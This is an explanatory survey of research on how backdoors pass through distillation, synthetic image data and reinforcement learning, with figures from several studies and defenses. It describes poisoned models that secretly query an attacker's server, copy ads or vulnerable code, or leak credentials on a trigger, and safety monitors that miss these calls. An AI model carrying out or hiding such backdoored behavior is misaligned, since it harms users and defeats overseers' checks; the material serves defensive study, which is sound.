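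Text can pass on other hidden properties. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on questions from a science test, then trained the smaller Qwen student only on the text of the teacher's number sequences. The student's score on held-out questions rose from 50.0% to 56.3%. With sequences from a teacher that had not trained on the test, its score fell to 47.4%. The researchers suggest that training on a test changes a model's outputs broadly, while a backdoor leaves them almost unchanged unless the trigger is present.

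### Backdoors in number sequences

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that have no apparent connection to it. In the original example, from Alex Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model told to prefer owls wrote number sequences, and a student model trained on them came to prefer owls too (recounted in Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Owls*). A backdoor is harder to pass on this way because the student has to learn both a behavior and the condition that triggers it.

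Dubiński and colleagues created teacher models by training a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with a female name and for none of the others. They then continued about 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names and no French. Students learned to match the teachers' probabilities, but only for the 29 tokens that can occur in such sequences, so the probabilities of unchosen tokens couldn't reveal any French either.

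The students responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none of the others. The rate was 20.2% for names that the teachers had never trained on, so the students had learned something about female names in general. The 23.5% is an average of three runs that varied widely, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. The researchers made transfer easier by keeping only the half of the sequences most typical of the teacher.

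In one further run, a student trained only on sampled tokens, with up to 4.5 million sequences. It first answered prompts with female names in French after about 3.4 million examples. The share of these prompts answered in French peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the last checkpoint.

This is far more data than the 90,000 sequences used with probabilities, but the comparison isn't exact. The first students went through their sequences 16 times, so they processed about 1.4 million examples. The run on text also used a different training setup for the student and a different kind of teacher, which the researchers had altered by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations instead of fine-tuning it. The experiment shows that text can carry the backdoor, but not exactly how much more data is needed with text than with probabilities.

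### Why teacher and student usually need the same base model

Number sequences can pass on a hidden trait because the teacher and the student start from the same weights. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On an input *x*, their outputs differ by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

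$$\delta = \eta\,J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\Delta$$

where η is the step size. To see whether this change goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

$$\Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\|J(x)\,\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever *x* is, so even a training step on a number sequence moves the student toward the teacher or, at worst, perpendicular to that direction. This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the backdoor, because number sequences may reveal only a part of Δ that is mostly unrelated to the trigger.

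The same calculation doesn't apply if the student starts from a different base model. The student's weights don't correspond to the teacher's in any particular way, so it can learn to produce the same numbers through quite different weight changes, which don't have to affect how it responds to names.

Dubiński and colleagues saw this difference with an ordinary skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the text of the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The copy's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, stayed at about 9.5%, although direct training on the task could raise it to 80.9%. Passing on the skill also took far less text than passing on the French backdoor, which fits the idea that a behavior tied to a trigger leaves fewer traces in ordinary output.

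A shared base model matters much less when the training data include the teacher's response to the trigger. In a study by De Muri and colleagues, one of the French-speaking students was a Mistral model with a Llama 2 teacher, and the trigger worked on it 68.6% of the time. The prompts contained the trigger words, so the student could learn the association from the teacher's probabilities without having weights similar to the teacher's.

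### What might reconcile the two results

Mansurov and colleagues found no transfer through sampled text, whereas Dubiński and colleagues found some. Their experiments with number sequences differ in several ways:

| | Mansurov and colleagues | Dubiński and colleagues, probabilities | Dubiński and colleagues, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One rare word or number, or a few common words | Any female name | Any female name |
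| Planted behavior | Refusal | French | French |
| Number sequences | 3,000 | About 90,000 | 4.5 million |
| Weights trained | All | Small additions to some layers | Very small additions to all layers |
| Success with probabilities | 2% to 35% | 15% to 39% | Not applicable |
| Success with text | 0% to 5.5%, about the same as without distillation | Not applicable | 17.0% at its peak, 8.5% at the end |

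The amount of data is the most convincing explanation. Mansurov and colleagues trained on 3,000 sequences three times, for a total of 9,000 examples counting repeats. The student that learned from text in the other study processed several hundred times as many before it gave its first French answer. An experiment with 9,000 examples therefore can't distinguish very slow transfer from none.

The training setup also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained only adapters, small sets of weights added to an otherwise frozen model. When students learned from probabilities, transfer was strongest with adapters only in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. With adapters of the same kind in all layers of both models, the French rate never exceeded 1%. They suggest that transfer weakens as the number of trainable weights grows. Training all the weights, as Mansurov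 and colleagues did, might therefore weaken transfer, but one of their Gemma students still refused 35% of triggered requests after learning from probabilities on number sequences.

The effect of the trigger's breadth is harder to judge. Base models already recognize female names as a group, so a student may learn to link French with them more easily than refusal with one arbitrary word. But Mansurov and colleagues found no advantage for common words on number sequences, so a trigger's frequency in ordinary language isn't enough. Neither study varied the trigger's breadth while holding the behavior, data and training setup fixed.

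Whether the prompts contain the trigger may matter more than any of these differences. Clarke and colleagues passed on their German backdoor through the text of only 105,000 number lists, but 5,000 of the prompts contained the trigger, so the student could connect the trigger with whatever was unusual about the lists that followed.

### When the student writes and the teacher corrects

In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer to each prompt, and the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Like reinforcement learning, this trains a model on its own answers, but the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

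In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who publishes a poisoned teacher and gets a few prompts with the trigger, but without answers, into the distillation data. When 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger, the backdoor worked on 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered requests for harmful content across four teacher-student pairs.

The next table compares methods with the trigger in 2% of prompts. Teacher and student were both Llama models with 3 billion parameters.

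| Method | Harmful answers with the trigger | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sequence distillation | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Probability distillation on the teacher's text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| The on-policy loss on the teacher's text | 53.3% | 16.7% |

Sequence distillation passed on a strong backdoor here, although it passed on none in the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues. Some of the prompts here contained the trigger, so the teacher's text openly showed the planted behavior. Training on the teacher's probabilities passed on the backdoor only slightly more strongly than training on its text, and the difference was well within the variation between runs. The large advantage for probabilities that Mansurov and colleagues measured may therefore be specific to data without the full trigger.

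The last row shows that the loss function can't explain why on-policy distillation did so much better, since the same loss was less effective on the teacher's text. The difference is that in on-policy distillation the student writes the answers itself. The backdoor still formed when Fu and colleagues removed all harmful answers before the teacher's correction, so it doesn't require the student to occasionally write something harmful that the teacher then encourages it to continue.

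The harmless answers are enough because the teacher's probabilities also cover tokens that the student didn't write. Take a point in an answer where the teacher gives token *v* a probability of *q*_T(*v*) if the prompt contains the trigger and *q*_C(*v*) if it doesn't. The trigger's effect on that token is

$$\delta(v) = \log\frac{q_T(v)}{q_C(v)}$$

If the student gives the token a probability of *p*(*v*), the trigger adds a push to that token's score in proportion to

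$$p(v)\,\big(\delta(v) - \bar\delta\big)$$

where δ̄ is the average of δ over all tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities. Training therefore raises the score of any token that the trigger favors more than average, such as the first word of a harmful answer, even if the student wrote a refusal. When the researchers averaged the teacher's log probabilities for matching prompts with and without the trigger, so that this difference disappeared, the students behaved almost the same with the trigger as without it.

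They turned this into a defense. For every prompt, software replaces uncommon words with synonyms and gets the teacher's probabilities for both versions. Wherever the two sets differ by more than a small threshold, the student learns from the probabilities for the rewritten prompt. This cut attack success from 89.2% to 15.0%, compared with 55.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The defense leaves common words unchanged, so it would probably miss the common-word triggers that De Muri and colleagues designed.

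### A clean teacher and poisoned images

A student can also acquire a backdoor that its teacher doesn't have. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, used a clean teacher and poisoned only the images on which it taught the student. The student minimized a mixture of two losses:

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first loss term measures how well the student fits the labels supplied with the images, and the second measures how closely it matches the teacher's probabilities. The student trains only on the labels when λ = 0 and only on the teacher's probabilities when λ = 1.

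An ordinary dirty-label attack, in which deer images with the trigger were labeled "frog", worked nearly every time on CIFAR-10 at λ = 0 but almost never at λ = 1. The clean teacher recognized the deer despite the trigger, and the student copied its answers. Self-training corrects false labels in the same way when the classifier replaces them with its own pseudo-labels.

Ma and colleagues then used adversarial perturbations to make the clean teacher mistake pictures of deer for frogs. They added the trigger and kept only the pictures that the teacher still classified as frogs. The student learned to associate the trigger with frogs, and the trigger then also worked on unperturbed deer. With six of the eleven perturbation methods, it worked more than 90% of the time even at λ = 1. The three weakest methods succeeded only 6% to 24% of the time, perhaps because the student learned to recognize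 the perturbation instead of the trigger.

DeHiB uses almost the same trick against self-training, but it mostly failed when the attacker didn't have the victim's labeled data. Ma and colleagues checked every poisoned picture on the teacher that would label it, which is realistic only if that teacher is public or the attacker can query it. Their main tests used one manipulated picture for every deer picture in the training set. When they replaced only 10% of the deer pictures, or about 1% of all the images, the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time. All the CIFAR tests used a single pair of classes, and the students classified only 61% to 82% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so these results are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a well-trained student.

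### A poisoned image generator

Developers who have too few photographs can use an image generator to make more. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if that generator was trained on poisoned pictures. The study used diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. The researchers added a trigger to pictures of one class in the generator's training data and left the labels correct. The generator then reproduced the trigger whenever somebody asked for that class.

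A text model with a rare trigger rarely writes poisoned answers, because few queries contain the trigger. The image generator produces poisoned pictures when given an ordinary class name, so a developer who wants equal numbers of pictures from ten classes will request the poisoned class a tenth of the time.

The researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. For comparison, they also poisoned the real training images directly, at the same rate. If every picture of the target class that the generator learned from carried the trigger, this corresponds to 5% of the classifier's training data, and if half of them did, to 2.5%. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

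| Trigger | Direct, 5% | Through the generator, all pictures triggered | Direct, 2.5% | Through the generator, half triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of waves | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| Label-consistent | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| Fine pattern that varies by image | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

When all the pictures carried a trigger, the two simpler triggers passed through the generator without loss, while the finely detailed ones became weaker. With half of the pictures triggered, every attack did worse through the generator than directly. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the generator reproducing the trigger less consistently when it is trained on a mixture. The classifiers' accuracy on clean pictures did not reveal the attacks, since the added images made them slightly more accurate than a classifier trained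 only on the real ones.

These generators were trained on poisoned pictures from the start, but most developers use a large pretrained generator. When the researchers fine-tuned one, Stable Diffusion, with ordinary training on pictures containing a finely detailed trigger, the resulting classifiers responded to it only 2.5% of the time. Such generators compress images before working on them and tend to smooth away small details, including triggers. A sturdier version of the trigger and a training objective designed to preserve it raised the rate to 46.5%, and the simpler wave pattern reached 63.7%. A poisoned picture in an ordinary fine-tuning set is therefore unlikely to spread a delicate trigger, but someone who deliberately builds and publishes a poisoned generator can do so.

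## Can reinforcement learning on clean tasks strengthen a dormant backdoor?

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks can strengthen a dormant backdoor if the planted behavior helps the model earn higher scores. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a behavior that two language models showed in at most 0.2% of their answers. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, without tampering with the tasks, the scoring or the training program. Afterward, the models showed the behavior in 40% to 98% of their answers to training questions and 13% to 30% of their answers to new ones.

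Scoring a model's answers with an independent check usually prevents confirmation bias, but it doesn't help when the planted behavior produces correct answers. Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining, so a behavior it rewards has many chances to spread.

### How scored answers change a model

Lai and colleagues used a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer *i* is its score *r*ᵢ minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

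$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, and one of them uses the planted behavior. Three of the eight are correct, so the average score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| Type of answer | Number | Score | Advantage |
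|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behavior, correct | 1 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Ordinary, correct | 2 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Ordinary, wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.77 |

The planted answer gets the same credit as the two ordinary correct ones. But the seven ordinary answers have an average advantage of −0.18 because most are wrong, so training shifts the model toward the planted behavior. The calculation uses only the scores, not how the model reached each answer.

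A behavior that supplies correct answers is reinforced most on hard questions. If all seven ordinary answers had been wrong, the planted answer would have had an advantage of 2.65. When all eight answers to an easy question are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

### Why the behavior must already occur

GRPO can only reward answers that the model writes. If a planted behavior occurs in 0.1% of answers, only about 0.8% of groups of eight answers contain it, and the other groups can't make it more common. A behavior that never occurs can't be reinforced, however much reward it would bring. An attacker therefore has to make the behavior occur at a small rate before GRPO starts.

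A simple model shows how much the size of the seed matters. Suppose a single adjustable score *s* sets the probability *p* = σ(*s*) that the model uses the behavior. Let Δ be the average advantage of answers with the behavior minus that of answers without it, which is 1.48 in the example. With step size η, a training step changes *s* on average by

$$\eta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The change is tiny when *p* is close to 0, because the behavior is hardly ever there to be rewarded. If we treat the growth as continuous and Δ as constant, the number of steps needed to get from a starting rate *p*₀ to 50% is

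$$k = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left(\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} - \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

For a rare behavior the first term dominates, so halving the behavior's starting rate roughly doubles the wait. If the behavior starts at 0.1%, reaching 1% takes 89% of the time needed to reach 50%, while going from 10% to 50% takes only about 1%. The behavior's rate therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises suddenly. Real training programs rescale their steps, so actual runs may not follow this timing. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in its study of how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning.

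Varied training tasks may partly make up for a small seed. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study reasoning about how to get reward, which can help on any task. In this model, the rarer the reasoning was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be for it to dominate by the end. Asking somebody else for the answer is equally general. It helps with both medical questions and arithmetic, whereas practice on medical questions does little for a model's arithmetic.

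### A habit of asking for the answer

Lai and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, by fine-tuning them on exam questions, arithmetic problems and database queries, along with poisoned examples. In the poisoned examples, the assistant sends the user's question to an outside server controlled by the attacker and uses the reply. They then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on clean tasks of the same kinds and on harder exam questions. In these experiments, the server had the correct answer to every question.

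These are the shares of answers for which the models consulted the server:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Afterward, training questions | Afterward, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% to 0.2% | nearly 100% | about 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% to 0.2% | about 98% | about 13% |

In three repeat runs with Claude Haiku, the rate on training questions rose only to between 40% and 65%, so the effect is reliable but its size varies. The rate was lower on questions from two data sets that the models had not trained on. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of variety in the training tasks. When they trained on seven data sets instead of five, a triggered version of the habit carried over to new questions much better.

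The habit spread suddenly, as the simple model predicts. Qwen's rate stayed at zero for 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300. Claude Haiku's rate began to rise around step 40.

Reward seems to have driven the growth in server use. In the Qwen run, answers that used the server began to show a clearly higher advantage around step 80, well before server use became common. Lai and colleagues call this order causal evidence, which is too strong, since one thing can precede another without causing it. The reported zero rate of server use also can't be exact, because some answers must have used the server by step 80 for their advantage to be measured.

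Accuracy in another Qwen run provides better support. It rose from 44% to 97% on the training questions while use of the server rose from 2% to 97%. If the server's answers were always right and the model's own accuracy had stayed at 44%, overall accuracy would have been about 74% when the model consulted the server for 53% of its answers, and 89% when it did so for 81%. The measured values were 80% and 91%, so nearly all of the apparent progress came from consulting the server, and the model itself had learned little about the subjects.

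### The run that failed

GRPO did not always strengthen the backdoor. Lai and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen on the same clean examples but less poisoned data, then trained it with the same 600 steps of GRPO, and it never developed the backdoor behavior. They conclude that a backdoor needs a minimum amount of initial poisoning before GRPO can strengthen it.

That minimum is hard to determine. The paper gives the failed run's poisoning rate as 2% of the fine-tuning data, but an appendix puts the poison below 1% in every experiment. The failed run might also have been too short, since a behavior that starts out much rarer takes much longer to become common. With the paper's listed training settings, Qwen writes 64 answers per step, or 38,400 in 600 steps. A behavior that appears in 0.1% of answers would occur about 38 times, while one that appears in 0.0001% would probably not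 occur at all.

A developer would find it just as hard to tell a dangerous seed from a harmless one in advance. Lai and colleagues tested their models on 200 to 500 new questions at a time. Even if none of 500 answers shows the behavior, its true rate could be as high as 0.6%, which is higher than the starting rate in the successful runs. A developer would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs 0.1% of the time.

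### The triggered version

A model that consults a stranger's server on every question is easy to catch. In a second set of experiments, the poisoned examples showed the server being consulted only when the prompt contained a trigger, and reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior too. On new questions with the trigger, the rate at which Qwen consulted the server rose from about 1% to 30% in 220 steps, while its rate without the trigger stayed at zero. Claude Haiku's rate with the trigger rose to about 73% in 100 steps, but it also consulted the server on about 7% of prompts without the trigger, which is often enough for an ordinary test to reveal.

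The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, up to 95% with the trigger. That figure matches numbers from a comparison of different triggers, but an appendix describes those numbers as rates before reinforcement learning, so they don't measure amplification.

The trigger has to be fairly common in the training tasks, or the model will rarely show the behavior and earn reward for it. This limits the attacker's choice of trigger, because one that is common in training may also turn up in ordinary use.

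In return, an attacker who uses a trigger needs far fewer poisoned examples. About 30 were enough for Qwen and nine for Claude Haiku, whereas the untriggered habit took about 3,000 in Qwen to reach a similar level. Lai and colleagues suggest that the untriggered attack has to overcome, on every input, the model's strong tendency to answer directly. Clean examples of direct answers contradict the untriggered habit, but not a rule that depends on a trigger.

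### Bias that comes with the correct answers

The server can also change what the model writes when it isn't consulting the server. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to everything the model writes in it. If the server sends a correct solution with an advertisement, and the model copies both, training reinforces both.

Lai and colleagues tested this with a brand of 3D printer. On 103 new questions about printers, the share of Qwen's answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68% during training, while the share that mentioned its previously preferred brand fell from 64% to 21%.

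In another test, the server added program code with a security flaw. Among answers in which Qwen did not consult the server, the share with the flaw rose from 6% to 72%. The share stayed at 2% in a model trained without the poisoned examples, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the increase. The effect was much weaker in Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, where the share rose from 12% to a peak of 22%.

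Claude Haiku refused to copy the advertisement, writing that the message seemed to be an attempt to make it promote a product, so it never acquired the bias. But it kept sending questions to the server, because a request for help contains nothing it was safety-trained to refuse. Lai and colleagues don't report testing the flawed code on Claude Haiku. They caution that a bias less obvious than an advertisement might succeed.

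### What the attack depends on

The attack works only if the model can reach outside servers during training and the attacker's server stays available. Cutting off network access would remove the reward for asking, because in these experiments a model whose request failed had to answer as if it had not asked. The training tasks must also overlap with the poisoned examples, or the model may never show the planted behavior.

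Above all, the behavior must earn a higher score than the model's own attempts. Lai and colleagues used the best possible server in these experiments so that its quality wouldn't affect the results. They assume that the developer trains on public tasks, for which an attacker can obtain the answers. On private tasks, the server would have to solve the problems, and if the victim is one of the strongest models available, the attacker may have nothing better to solve them with.

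A developer who monitors the model's behavior during training has a good chance of noticing the backdoor. The tasks never mentioned tools, so every outside request was out of place, and by the end nearly every answer to a training question included one. Lai and colleagues found that general safety checks missed this. Llama Guard, a program that screens text for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers from the Claude Haiku run, and none of the 13 had used the server. A language model instructed to look for unauthorized actions raised 22 alarms, one of them correct. A simple count of requests to unfamiliar addresses would probably have done better than either.

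### Clean training that leaves a backdoor alone

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks barely changed the backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors*. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with agents that repair software. Their backdoor makes an agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when a certain comment appears in the code.

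It worked every time at first, and supervised fine-tuning on clean tasks then removed most of it. The researchers also made a more durable version by training the model further before its release, so that the backdoor was stronger and conflicted less with clean training. The table shows how often each version worked before and after 150 steps of GRPO on clean tasks:

| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor, before | After | Durable backdoor, before | After |
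|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, two of the six rates rose noticeably, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. Zhan and colleagues can't explain the increases. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, and these are the two largest of twelve differences, so they could easily be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues also say that the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* stayed about the same during reinforcement learning that improved the agents' ordinary work.

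The difference in reward fits these results. Zhan and colleagues gave full credit for a working repair and partial credit for one that resembled the correct solution, and leaking a password file does not help earn either. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to leave a behavior unchanged if it does not affect the score and to suppress it if it lowers the score.

But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reward, because the trigger was also missing from the clean tasks. Zhan and colleagues never saw the planted behavior in 100 test prompts without the trigger at any stage of GRPO. If the agent doesn't show the behavior during training, *p* and the push are both practically zero, whatever the reward would have been. For the same reason, clean training can't penalize a backdoor that stays dormant. It could still damage the backdoor while changing other things, but reinforcement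 learning may change too little for that. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the changes inside the model are small and gradual, and mostly bring out what it could already do, though other researchers dispute the last point.

Researchers from Apollo Research and other organizations have begun to measure such effects more generally, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. A more direct test for backdoors, which Lai and colleagues don't report, would be to repeat their experiment with the same poisoned model and a server that returns useless answers. The model would still show the behavior during training, but it would no longer increase the reward. If reward is the cause, the behavior should stay rare or disappear.
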